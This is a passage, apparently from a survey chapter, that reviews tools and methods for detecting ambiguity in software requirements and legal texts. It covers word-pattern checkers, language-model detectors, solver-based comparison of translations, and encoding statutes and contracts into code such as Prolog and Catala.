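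The average recall of 82% does not count a defect as missed if the word was absent from Smella's dictionaries. Femmer and colleagues regarded such gaps as a matter of configuration, but a team that uses the tool as supplied would miss more defects.

A flag can fit the definition and still be unimportant. Two practitioners at the web development company reviewed 20 correct flags. They considered 13 relevant and would have fixed ten. They already knew about 11 of the 13, and of the two that were new to them, they would have fixed only one in the long term. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a tool's precision can greatly overstate how much an experienced team learns from its flags.

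### One set of flags, two judgments

The railway study shows how much a tool's scores depend on who labels the text. An engineer at a signalling company wrote patterns for ten kinds of defect and tested them on 241 requirements she had labeled herself. Recall was 88% and precision was 64%. She had chosen a sample in which about half the requirements were defective, so flagging every requirement would have given a precision of about 50%.

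She then ran the patterns on another 1,866 requirements. Recall was 85%, but precision fell to 6%. A colleague with ten years' experience had reviewed them before the study and rejected only about 5%, so flagging requirements at random would have been almost as precise.

The colleague had used a different standard. He knew the project well enough to work out what many unclear phrases meant, and rejected only requirements with serious problems of substance. For example, he accepted one that asked for a process to work "as effectively as possible", because later requirements clarified it.

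The engineer and another colleague, neither of whom knew the project, then judged the same flags by the wording alone. A flag counted as right if either agreed with it. Precision rose from 6% to 77%, although the requirements and patterns were the same. The team then set the program to ignore some harmless expressions, such as "it shall be possible" and "manually", which raised precision to 83%.

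The 83% would probably be lower on a new document, because the team chose the exceptions after studying the false alarms in this one. The engineer who wrote the patterns was also one of the two judges, though the two mostly agreed. The judges reviewed only requirements the program had flagged, so they could not measure how many defects it had missed by their stricter standard. Ferrari and colleagues nevertheless report the 83% alongside the earlier 85% recall, which was based on the first reviewer's definition of a defect.

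Precision and recall measure how closely a tool agrees with the people who labeled the text, so neither standard shows which requirements would have caused trouble or how much damage the tool would prevent. In the cancelled Dutch project, for example, ambiguous wording was common but explained almost none of the serious issues that researchers examined.

### Suggested rewrites

Grammar-aware tools can also check the structure of a whole sentence. *Automated Smell Detection and Recommendation in Natural Language Requirements* (Veizaga, Shin and Briand, 2023) presents Paska, a tool that checks whether the parts of a requirement appear in a fixed order: any limits on its scope, any conditions, an actor, a verb such as "must", and the action. It flags missing and misplaced parts, passives, and imprecise verbs such as "process" and "support".

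One example in the Paska paper begins "When a rejection order is received" and requires System-A to raise an alert. Paska flags the passive because the condition doesn't name who receives the order. It can then suggest a template, roughly "When [actor] [action], then [actor] must [action]". Paska leaves the rewriting to the analyst, who has to find out which system receives the order to fill in the first actor.

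Veizaga and colleagues used 2,725 requirements from 13 financial systems. They developed Paska on six of the systems and tested it on 1,321 requirements from the other seven, where precision and recall were both 89%. This result is more reliable than the railway study's 83% because Paska was tested on unseen documents. But only ten of the test requirements contained what Paska labels coordination ambiguity (any set of conditions joined by "or"), while 269 contained a passive. The 89% therefore mainly measures how well Paska finds passives and incomplete sentences.

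For requirements that had a smell, the templates Paska suggested matched the annotators' choices with 90% precision and 87% recall. These figures don't measure whether Paska helps analysts write clearer requirements.

### Recall against precision

Suppose a specification has 1,000 sentences, 50 of them defective. At Smella's average recall of 82%, the tool would find 41 of the 50 and miss 9. At its average precision of 59%, it would also raise about 28 false flags.

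The next table repeats the calculation with other scores. SREE's scores are measured against the experienced engineer's verdicts on the same 1,866 railway requirements. The table can't be used to rank the tools, because the people who judged Smella's flags used a different standard.

| Scores used (precision, recall) | Defects found | Wrong flags | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smella, averaged over smells (59%, 82%) | 41 | 28 | 9 |
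| Smella, all sampled flags together (48%, 87%) | 44 | 48 | 6 |
| First railway patterns (5.81%, 85.4%) | 43 | 692 | 7 |
| SREE (5.45%, 96.6%) | 48 | 838 | 2 |

Berry and several co-authors argue that a tool of this kind needs close to 100% recall. If it misses some defects, a reviewer has to read the whole document anyway, so the tool saves no work. It may even do harm, because a reviewer who trusts it stops looking for the defects it is supposed to find.

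Femmer and colleagues answer that people use spelling checkers every day even though they miss many errors, so precision might matter more than recall. A tool that is wrong half the time wastes effort and annoys its users. Ferrari and colleagues add that analysts tend to distrust a noisy tool if they can't see how it works or adjust it.

At first sight, the time needed to dismiss a wrong flag supports Berry's position. Femmer and colleagues found that checking a flag often takes only a few seconds. At five seconds each, dismissing 28 wrong flags takes about two minutes, and dismissing 838 takes about 70 minutes. Spending an extra hour or so to find seven more defects would be worthwhile if even one of them was likely to be expensive.

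But this assumes that the reviewer still pays attention after hundreds of false alarms, and that each correct flag points to the actual problem. SREE flagged a railway requirement about turning trains "without restriction" because of the plural "trains". The experienced engineer had rejected the requirement because nobody could test "without restriction". The study counted the flag as a success, but a reviewer who checked only the word "trains" would have found nothing wrong. SREE would probably flag the pump requirement too, for the plural "pumps", and the reviewer could dismiss the flag without thinking about waves.

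Berry's argument works best for kinds of words that a list can cover completely. If a tool reliably marks every pronoun, a reviewer can stop searching for pronouns and spend the time deciding what each one refers to. No list can cover every vague adjective or technical term, so the reviewer still has to search for those.

### Inspection and checklists

Femmer and colleagues also compared Smella with human reviews. Groups of five to seven students used a checklist to inspect other teams' specifications for 90 minutes. In ten of these reviews, they found an average of 38 defects per document. Smella flagged some of these problems but not others. The problems it flagged included sentences that were hard to understand, optional wording for things the writer meant to be mandatory, and qualities that nobody could measure. The researchers did not calculate the overlap, because student work may not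 be typical.

People still have to read the document because some defects found in the railway study did not depend on a suspicious word or an unclear structure. One requirement specified that a brake symbol should be green when the brake is not active and grey when the brake is not active. Another required a communication protocol that the engineers considered unsuitable for the system.

*QuARS* (Goldenson, Ferguson and colleagues, 2005) reports that the QuARS tool detected defects in industrial documents that human inspectors often miss. A program applies the same rule to every page and doesn't unconsciously settle on one meaning, as a reader might, but it can't tell whether another meaning is plausible.

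A checklist can help a reviewer consider other meanings, especially if its questions are about the flagged word and not just whether the sentence is ambiguous. For "as soon as", the reviewer can ask for the latest acceptable time, and for "printers", whether the rule applies to each printer or to all of them together. Having to write down the answer prevents the reviewer from simply ticking a box and lets the client check it.

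The person who wrote the sentence can often answer these questions fastest. Ferrari and colleagues therefore recommend that writers run the tool before sending the document to a reviewer. The railway patterns flagged 1,317 passives in the 1,866 requirements, so the passive was evidently the writers' normal style. The engineer who wrote the patterns became a stricter judge of requirements and later began teaching the company's requirements writers to write more clearly.

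## Language models as detectors, and the comparison of independent readings

Unlike a program that searches for listed words, a language model might be able to judge whether a second meaning is plausible, because it has learned from a vast amount of text how people use words. The simplest way to use one is to ask it whether a requirement is ambiguous. The alternative is to have several readers, human or machine, interpret the requirement separately and then compare their interpretations. Comparison can reveal an ambiguity that no reader noticed, so it can work even when readers disambiguate unconsciously.

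### Asking a model

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang and colleagues tested direct questions with Orchid, a collection of 1,304 small programming tasks from two existing benchmarks. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote each task four times, adding a lexical, syntactic or semantic ambiguity or a vague phrase, which produced 5,216 ambiguous versions. One asks for a program that shifts the digits of a number "in a direction", which could be left or right. Experts spent more than 246 hours individually checking 1,312 of the versions.

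The researchers first had six models write programs from the clear and ambiguous versions. They used the original tests for both, so a program based on another reasonable reading counted as a failure. Ambiguity lowered the success rate by an average of 7.2 percentage points, or about 4.2 points without GPT-4. On the tasks from one benchmark, GPT-4's success rate fell by 27 to 32 points for every kind of ambiguity, and such a uniform drop may have some cause other than ambiguity.

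They then asked five of the models whether each version was ambiguous. Precision was around 50%, which is no better than chance, because half the texts in each comparison were ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly everything. On one set of 164 tasks it caught every semantic ambiguity, but its precision of 50.3% implies that it also flagged about 162 of the 164 clear originals.

The models were also poor at locating the problem. On the same tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the syntactic ambiguities but identified the ambiguous phrase in only 25% of them. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, though, because Yang and colleagues removed the sample inputs and outputs from the original tasks, and such examples can resolve ambiguities in the wording.

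The models in this study came out between March 2023 and January 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on requirements for physical systems such as cars and robots. The table shows how often each reader correctly classified a requirement as ambiguous or clear. The first dataset, AmbiEval, pairs each ambiguous requirement with a clear version, so guessing would score about 50%.

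| Reader | AmbiEval | DeepSTL | STL-DivEn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 52.8% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.2% | 57.1% | 54.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.1% |
| Three computer science students | 72.0% | 72.9% | 71.9% |
| Detector trained for the task | 93.1% | 92.5% | 91.2% |

The detector in the last row uses a small language model, LLaMA 3-8B, to turn each requirement into a list of numbers. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on these numbers to place ambiguous requirements close together and far from clear ones. Its scores are impressive but may not carry over to other documents, because GPT-4o made the ambiguous training examples by rewriting clear requirements in two set ways, such as replacing a signal's name with "it". The AmbiEval test examples came from the same process. The other two datasets also consist largely of computer-generated sentences, which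 are more uniform than those in a contract.

Poor detection can do harm if a program acts on it. For example, a needless question can lead a user to change a sentence that was already clear. Fang and colleagues let five general-purpose models decide what to ask users before translating requirements into formulas. Asking brought all five models' formulas closer to the correct ones on the DeepSTL dataset, but all five did slightly worse on the STL-DivEn dataset.

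### How many readers are enough

In Davis's ten-person test, each person explains what a sentence means, and nobody has to judge whether it is ambiguous. Davis concluded that a sentence with more than one interpretation is "probably ambiguous", and Berry and colleagues would leave out "probably".

Agreement among independent readers is stronger evidence that a sentence is unambiguous when there are more readers. Suppose one in ten of a document's potential users would read a sentence differently from the rest. The chance that a random panel of ten includes none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The panel must have at least 29 readers to bring that chance below 5%.

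The choice of readers matters too. Berry and colleagues consider a specification useful if most of its programmers, customers and users understand it well enough, so a panel of programmers alone would leave out two of the groups. Harwell and colleagues, whom they quote, instead ask for agreement among users "with similar backgrounds". Disagreement within such a group is less likely to come from one person's ignorance of the field, but its members are also more likely to share an assumption that the document never states.

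A memory test is another way to collect interpretations. In lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, Kuehl and Hawker suggest taking the document away and asking each participant to write down what they remember of it. They treat differences between the answers as signs of ambiguous passages, though some will come only from lapses of memory. The test is realistic because few people consult the written requirements while they work.

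### Simulated readers

A team that can't assemble a panel of readers might simulate one. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* describes a program that uses language models to write questions about doubtful terms. The program looks for an answer to each question in the specification and, if it finds none, searches three collections of Wikipedia articles that represent a novice, an intermediate and an expert reader. For a road-weather system, these collections held 99, 5,385 and 31,774 articles. If the best-matching passages from the three collections are similar enough, the program treats the requirement as clear.

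Experts in transport systems labeled 76 of 288 requirements as ambiguous. GPT-4o-mini's recall of 0.75 is a macro average, which normally gives the ambiguous and the clear requirements equal weight, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.5. The experts saw interpretations written by GPT-4 before labeling the requirements, which may have influenced their labels.

Some misses show why similar passages are weak evidence of a shared meaning. One requirement was that the system must detect "data submission errors". The model generated a sensible question about which errors this meant, such as missing fields or bad formatting. But the passages from all three collections were vague in much the same way, and the program counted this as agreement.

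The program also suggests wording meant to be clearer, but it can be worse than the original. A requirement for a road traffic system mentioned "measures of effectiveness" without listing them. One suggested rewrite specified measures of daylight, with thresholds in lux, which made the requirement more precise but unrelated to traffic.

### Comparing translations with a solver

Logic allows a stricter comparison than similarity between passages. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, present VERIMED, a system that translates each requirement into logic several times and checks whether the translations are equivalent. They tested it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood outside the body. It works as follows:

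1. The researchers fix a list of 85 variables, such as the temperature of the dialysis fluid and whether the alarm is on, so that every translation uses the same vocabulary.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translates the requirement into a formula five times, with a setting that lets its answers vary.
3. A solver, a program that can find values that make a formula true, compares the translations in pairs. For translations A and B, it looks for a state of the machine that A allows and B forbids, and then for one that B allows and A forbids.
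4. If neither search finds a state for any pair, VERIMED treats the requirement as having one reading. Otherwise it flags the requirement and reports a state on which two translations differ.
5. The model uses that state to rewrite the requirement, and the process repeats until all the translations agree. A person then reviews the new wording.

With C for background facts, such as that a flow rate can't be negative, the two searches look for a state that satisfies:

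- C ∧ A ∧ ¬B
- C ∧ B ∧ ¬A

The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Suppose the fluid must be "within 33 to 40°C". Translation A includes both endpoints (33 ≤ T ≤ 40) and translation B excludes them (33 < T < 40). The first search finds a state such as T = 33. The second finds nothing, because A allows every temperature that B allows. A program that ran only the second search would miss the difference.

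The state the solver finds corresponds to the situation s in the definition of ambiguity, where two readings require different conduct. From it, the reviewer can ask a specific question, in this case whether 33°C is acceptable.

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and after these were rewritten, the translations of all 12 agreed. Two of the 12 set limits for detecting air, 0.2 mL at flows of 0 to 200 mL per minute and 0.3 mL at 200 to 400. It is unclear which limit applies at exactly 200, much like the ambiguity in Davis's requirement about twelve aircraft. The rewrites apply the lower limit at 200. That may be right, but it came from the model, and an engineer still has to confirm it.

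Nobody labeled the 64 requirements independently, so VERIMED's precision and recall for ambiguity can't be calculated from the study. The counts may also be unreliable, because Hall and Eiers list 14 different translations of one requirement but say they took only five.

That requirement also shows that agreement after a rewrite doesn't prove the rewrite is good. In the original wording, a pump delivers an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume". The rewrite changed this to "at exactly the set rate". The translations now agree, but the option of setting a volume is gone.

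VERIMED also describes only the machine's current state, so it can express "the pump is off" but only approximate "the pump stops and remains stopped". The nuclear plant's requirement about the water level would be hard to express this way, because its four readings all depend on how the level changes over time.

### Comparing finished programs

When a machine can write the whole program, a team can compare what the programs do without analyzing the logic. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) suggests giving a specification to two engineers, or to two independent language models, and checking whether the resulting programs have the same external behavior. The idea comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that their mistakes will differ. Monperrus offers this check as a rule of thumb and didn't test how well it finds ambiguity.

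Figures in the Orchid study come close to such a test. Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs per task and measured how often two of them conflicted, meaning they passed different tests. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the chance that a conflict between two programs comes from an ambiguous requirement, assuming that one requirement in ten is ambiguous.

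| Programs compared | Conflicts, clear tasks | Conflicts, ambiguous tasks | Chance that a conflict points to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder with itself, easier tasks | 5.7% | 22.1% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with itself, easier tasks | 14.1% | 28.3% | 18% |
| Five models together, easier tasks | 30.6% | 36.5% | 12% |
| Five models together, harder tasks | 51.0% | 57.3% | 11% |

Choosing requirements on which the five models conflict is hardly better than choosing at random, which would find an ambiguous one 10% of the time. This is mainly because weak models write many faulty programs. CodeLlama, one of the five, passed only 6% of the harder tasks even when the wording was clear. Conflicts among models that make fewer mistakes should indicate ambiguity more reliably, so Monperrus's suggestion may work better now than these figures imply.

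Comparing programs also reveals an ambiguity only if the tests include an input on which the programs differ. A solver searches for such an input, whereas a tester has to think of one.

### Five judges of rules written for AI

Developers also write rules in ordinary language for AI systems to follow. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with a list of principles it calls a constitution. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from this constitution and had five language models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them.

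They measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y, and the sum covers all the verdicts. Entropy is zero when all five judges agree. If they choose between "complies" and "does not comply", entropy is 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five judges disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. Occasional mistakes could produce this much disagreement, because a single mistake is enough to break unanimity. If each judge made a random mistake 13% of the time, the five would fail to agree in about half of all cases, even for a perfectly clear rule. Mistakes are a less likely explanation for the two rules with the most disagreement, which split the judges in more than 85% of conversations. The judges would have to make random mistakes in about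 a third of their verdicts to produce that result.

One of those two rules requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It is hard to say whether correcting someone's spelling indicates that desire. The problem here is probably vagueness more than ambiguity, and a vote among judges can't distinguish the two.

He and colleagues then wrote 12 instructions for interpreting rules, ten of them adapted from canons used by courts and the other two asking for a narrow or a broad reading. For the five most divisive rules, the judges usually agreed more when they all followed the same instruction than when they had none. The benefit varied, and agreement on the rule about humanity improved under only a few of the instructions.

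A shared instruction makes verdicts more consistent because every reader resolves an ambiguity the same way, whether or not the author meant it that way. A rule for reading "and" before "or" has the same effect. Anyone looking for ambiguity should therefore give each reader a different instruction. He et al. do this in another part of their work, where one model judges a rule under each of the 12 instructions and another rewrites the rule to reduce the disagreement. They report that the rewriting also made verdicts more consistent.

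### Mistaken disagreement and mistaken agreement

Disagreement shows that a text is ambiguous only if each reading is plausible, because one reader may have made a mistake. Fang and colleagues provide an example. Their system's clarified requirement is that a signal must decrease by 0.5 for 30 seconds, counted from the first time another signal exceeds 0.2. The printed formula instead starts the 30 seconds at time zero and requires the signal to stay below 0.5 rather than decrease by 0.5. A second translator who got both points right would disagree with this formula, even though the sentence is clear about when the 30 seconds begin.

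Some of VERIMED's flags may have a similar cause. One flagged requirement was that the software "put the machine in bypass" and sound an alarm. The rewrite changed little except that phrase, which became "activate bypass mode". Few engineers would see a difference in meaning. The model's translations probably differed in which of the 85 variables they used. A reviewer can dismiss such a flag if no competent reader could defend both translations.

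Agreement between readings can also mislead, and such errors are harder to catch because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. Hall and Eiers warn that a model tends to settle on the reading that was most common in its training text. Five translations by one model may therefore all make the same choice. Using different models helps only if they tend towards different readings. The five judges in He and colleagues' study came from three companies, yet all five leaned towards broad readings when they had no instruction. If a rule's author meant it narrowly, all five judges could agree and still be wrong.

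VERIMED probably missed an ambiguity in the dialysis requirements. In one, the fluid's conductivity, a measure of how much salt it contains, "must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm". This could limit the values that staff may set, or it could mean that the measured conductivity never leaves the range. VERIMED's translations agreed, so it raised no flag, and its formula for the whole machine was based on the second reading. But another requirement specifies what the machine must do when conductivity goes out of range. That requirement would never apply under the second reading, and whoever wrote it presumably expected conductivity to go out of range at times.

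The solver found this conflict only in a separate check for redundant requirements. VERIMED did flag the temperature requirement, which has almost the same wording, because the translations differed over the endpoints. In the rewrite, the model changed "parameter" to "setting", which matches the first reading.

Repeating the translation would probably not reveal the problem with conductivity. A sixth reader who operates dialysis machines would be more useful than another sample from the same model.

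## Translating statutes and contracts into code

VERIMED translates requirements into logic in order to check them. Governments and companies also translate rules into code so that a computer can apply them, for example to calculate a tax or a benefit. Whoever writes the code has to settle questions that the English leaves open. Take an invented benefit rule:

1. A resident is entitled to a heating grant if the resident is 65 or over or receives a disability pension, unless the resident lives in a care home.
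2. The resident must claim the grant within one month of moving to the town.

The exception for care homes may apply to everybody or only to people who qualify through a disability pension. A programmer could therefore write the first line in two ways:

- Exception for everybody: (age ≥ 65 or pension) and not care_home
- Exception for disability pensioners only: age ≥ 65 or (pension and not care_home)

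Rosa is 70, lives in a care home, has no disability pension and claimed a week after she moved. She gets the grant only if the exception is limited to disability pensioners.

The programmer has to settle this, although the drafter of the English rule could leave it open. Even leaving out the brackets is a choice, because most programming languages then group "and" before "or", so Rosa gets paid.

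The deadline in the second line raises a similar problem. Suppose Rosa moved on 31 January and claimed on 1 March. There is no 31 February, so a program might move the deadline back to the last day of February and reject the claim, or forward to 1 March and accept it. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) examines such dates and finds that no rounding method is always best.

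As with any formal notation, the programmer may choose one reading without noticing. People discover the ambiguity only if somebody also writes the other version or asks about a person like Rosa.

### Allen's notation for drafters

Lawyers considered using logic this way before they had computers to run it. Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, proposed that drafters break a legal sentence into numbered parts and mark how they connect. A single line between the conditions and the result means "if", and a double line means "if and only if". "OR" in capitals means one or the other but not both, while "&OR" allows both.

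Allen tried this on section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, which let a seller cancel a sale if the buyer did not yet have the goods, the buyer had backed out or otherwise failed to perform, and the seller gave the buyer notice. The three conditions together are clearly enough, but the section doesn't make clear whether each is necessary. If notice is necessary, a seller can't cancel without it, but if it isn't, some other rule may still allow the cancellation. Each of the three conditions could be necessary or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. Allen preferred the one in which none is necessary, partly because another section seemed to give sellers a different way to cancel.

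Allen's notation also kept the ordinary lowercase "or" and "if" for drafters who wanted to leave a point open. This deliberate ambiguity works when only people have to read the text, but a computer that has to decide whether to pay Rosa can't act on an "or" with two meanings.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translates a large part of the 1981 act into Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules of the form "A if B and C". The act's first clause makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there, and the Prolog rule follows this wording closely.

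The clause doesn't specify when the person becomes a citizen, which matters for other parts of the act. For most people, the researchers chose the date of birth. The choice was harder for newborns found abandoned. The act treats them as if they had been born in the country to a qualifying parent, which again suggests the date of birth, but that date may be unknown. The researchers used the date the baby was found, which they described as an approximation that would be easy to change.

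Later sections of the act required changes to rules that had seemed finished. For example, a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate when the parents married. "X is a parent of Y" therefore had to become "X is a parent of Y on date Z", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change.

The program treats a person as still a citizen if it finds no record that they have given up citizenship. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, explains that treating whatever is unknown as false avoided the need for a fuller but less efficient logic. This assumption also has a legal effect because, like the burden of proof in *Frigaliment*, it determines the outcome when evidence is missing.

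Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities than they had expected and could usually tell which meaning Parliament intended. This is only weak evidence that the act was clear, because they wrote one encoding as a team and would not have counted any ambiguity that they all resolved without noticing.

### Catala and French benefits

Statutes often state a general rule and add exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs away. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed around this pattern. One example is an American tax rule that lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. In Catala, the programmer writes the $250,000 limit as the general definition and labels the $500,000 limit an exception.

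Without that label, both limits would apply to a qualifying couple, and the program would stop with an error instead of picking one. The error is a useful warning that nobody has settled which rule takes priority, but it appears only when somebody runs the program on such a couple. A programmer who assumes an order will add the label without questioning that order. Catala wouldn't have helped with Rosa's grant either, since the programmer must still decide what the exception is an exception to.

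The 2021 version of Catala had no built-in unit for a year, so programmers had to convert "2 years" into days. For the home-sale rule, they used 365 days a year, as specified in a tax regulation. The rule requires the seller to have owned the home for two years and lived in it for two years, and the programmers had to state explicitly that the two periods don't need to overlap.

Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a programmer and a lawyer write the code together, placing each paragraph of the law directly above its translation. They needed four two-hour sessions to encode about 15% of the home-sale section. At French agencies, lawyers normally write a specification in ordinary language, and programmers then turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. In interviews at one agency, the researchers learned that programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what the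 specification meant.

The researchers also encoded the 27 articles of the social security code that define French family benefits. When they compared their program with the code behind an official benefits simulator, they found that the simulator wrongly applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories, whom the law exempts. A second encoding can therefore help find errors, although this one came from a missed exception rather than an ambiguous one.

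Housing benefits provided better examples of ambiguity. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic* describes an automatic check that found places in a Catala version of the French rules where the result depends on how the program rounds a date. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examines the government's own calculation. The researchers had no access to its source code, so they rebuilt the calculation and met the officials who write the housing law. They identified three types of "unnoticed micro-choices" in the programming.

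### Several people encoding the same law

A more direct way to find such choices is to have several people encode the same text separately. Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley (2024) had three legally trained research assistants each encode the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on exceptions to copyright. They then met for two hours to agree on key legal terms before working alone on other sections in the second week.

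*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) compares their results with a follow-up in Dhaka. Two groups of four students learned a fixed method for turning sentences into terms and rules. They encoded some sections while researchers monitored them, and they encoded others without help. The table shows the share of terms and rules that matched, before and after the researchers reconciled differences in naming and style by hand.

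| Coders | Terms, as written | Terms, reconciled | Rules, as written | Rules, reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, working alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Australia, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Dhaka, working without help | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Dhaka, with monitoring | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

Many of the differences in the Australian experiment had no legal significance. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, and another might write it as two. Coders also differed in how finely they divided the text. One treated "research or study" as a single term and another split it in two, which could matter because an Australian court has considered the two purposes separately. In another provision, a decision-maker "shall" consider five matters, but one of the three coders did not encode them as obligations.

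The scores therefore exaggerate how much the coders disagreed about the law. They compare how people wrote the rules, not which uses of a work the rules would allow. High scores can also be misleading. The students in Dhaka agreed almost completely when researchers monitored them, but on only 38% of the rules when they worked without help. The two tasks used different sections, so some of the drop may be due to harder text. But the monitors may also have steered both groups towards the same reading, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the law was clear.

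### Encodings by language models

Language models have made it much easier to produce several encodings of the same text. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models encode ten provisions of European Union law and compared the decisions each version led to. Each encoding is a tree of yes-or-no conditions ending in one result, such as "this practice is prohibited". One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A solver then searched each pair of encodings for combinations of facts that gave different results, and Claude turned selected combinations into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

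Of 360 pairs of trees, 304 had enough conditions in common for a useful comparison. About half of these gave different results in at least one case. The number of disagreements had almost no correlation with how much of the two trees matched, so trees that looked similar could still give different results. Vernie and Grabmair note that *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) also reports encodings with similar structures but different outcomes.

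One of the stories concerns a company that sells police forces a system for inferring people's race from their faces. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans such systems but has an exception that mentions both "lawfully acquired" biometric data and law enforcement. Four models encoded the exception to cover any use in law enforcement, while four others also required the data to be lawfully acquired, so their encodings ban the system. How far a qualifier reaches in a list is an old problem, and commentators on the act also disagree about this one. Comparing the encodings thus revealed a real ambiguity and gave a lawyer a specific case to decide.

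Not every disagreement was of this kind. In a story about a gym membership, one model mistakenly joined two conditions with "and" where the law requires only one of them. Other disagreements might disappear with more context, because the models saw only the text of each article, without the definitions elsewhere in the law or any official guidance. Some could also come from errors in matching the conditions, and the researchers had no reliable way to measure those errors.

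Like VERIMED, the comparison also misses any error that all the encodings share. In the gym case, two models gave different outcomes, but both wrongly treated a rule about when to presume that a term was not negotiated as a complete definition of non-negotiated terms.

A single encoding can be wrong without any sign of it. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports tests of a model from January 2024. Once, the model called a function that didn't exist, which was easy to catch because the program would not run. Other programs ran and looked plausible but were wrong, and one contradicted the model's own note about what a test should show. Newer models translate better, but a plausible program still needs tests on cases where the possible readings differ.

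### Contracts

Contracts that contain calculations can be suitable for translation into code. In *Chartbrook*, the landowner and the developer disagreed about what to multiply by 23.4%. Writing a formula would have forced the drafter to decide where the brackets went. This would have prevented the dispute only if both parties had checked the formula, because each side's lawyer might have confidently written a different one. It is safer for each side to write its own formula and for both to calculate the payment for a few sample flats before signing.

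Researchers have developed programming languages for contracts, including Stipula. Vernie and Grabmair also cite Khoja and colleagues (2025), who translate contract clauses into logic and use a solver to find clauses that contradict each other. Checking for contradictions is different from checking for ambiguity. Neither formula in *Chartbrook* contains a contradiction, so either could pass a consistency check while the parties still disagreed about millions of pounds.

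### The objection that code hides choices

The main objection to encoding legal texts has three steps:

1. The encoder must choose one reading, because a program can't run with the question left open.
2. The finished program contains only the chosen reading, so the choice may hide the ambiguity from everyone who uses the program.
3. Officials then apply the program as if it were the law, which gives the encoder's choice an authority that the text never gave it.

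In Rosa's case, a clerk would see that the computer had refused the grant, but not that the rule had another reading under which Rosa was entitled to the money.

There is evidence for each step. *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on a testing tool for Catala programs, acknowledges that translating law into code is a form of legal interpretation and can be wrong. The unnoticed choices in the French housing program illustrate the second step. The third step is plausible because French programmers often work without looking at the statute.

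Lawyers also find it hard to check the code. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 French law students a short introduction to Catala and a program with a deliberate mistake, a reversed "less than or equal to" sign. Seven students said they could certify that the program did exactly what the law required, but five of them missed the mistake. The researchers found the results encouraging, given that the session lasted two hours and covered an unfamiliar American law.

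One reply is to log each choice beside the code, with the rejected reading and the reason. The log for the heating grant could record that the exception covers everybody and name the official who decided this. Catala makes such notes easy to add because its layout already puts the legal text beside the code. But people can only log the choices they notice, so a log works best after somebody has compared independent encodings.

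Another reply is to keep the alternative encodings and run them all. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes s(LAW), a programming language that returns several answers when the result depends on how someone resolves an ambiguity. For Rosa, it could report that the grant depends on whom the exception covers. The number of versions grows quickly, since ten independent choices between two readings produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 programs. But most claimants would get the same answer from every version, so the office would need to look only at the rest. It would still have to decide whether to pay Rosa, but the clerk would know that her case depends on an ambiguity.

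It is best to return the question to the drafter, preferably before the text takes effect. In 1984, Sergot and colleagues showed their program to officials who had helped draft the Nationality Act, and the officials said such a program could help with drafting. Once a statute is in force, its drafter can no longer settle the question. The legislature has to amend the law or a court has to interpret it, and a benefits office may have to choose a reading in the meantime. The parties to a contract can amend it whenever they agree, which is much easier before either knows which reading will cost it money.

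*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes pairing provisions with code that would have only the authority the legislation gives it. A statute could provide that the English text prevails over the code. That would help Rosa in court, but not if she accepts the computer's refusal and never appeals.

### What code cannot settle

Suppose the heating rule required residents to claim "within a reasonable time". A programmer could replace this with 30 days, but a resident who spent six weeks in hospital after moving might then lose a grant that the original wording allowed. Alternatively, the program could prompt a clerk to decide whether the delay was reasonable. This keeps the original standard, but the code doesn't explain what counts as reasonable.

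Sergot and colleagues took a similar approach to vague terms. Their program could answer that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character", leaving a person to judge his character. The Australian coders marked phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment" with an asterisk to show that a person had to interpret them. Catala's designers aimed only at laws that mostly describe a calculation, where such judgments are rare.

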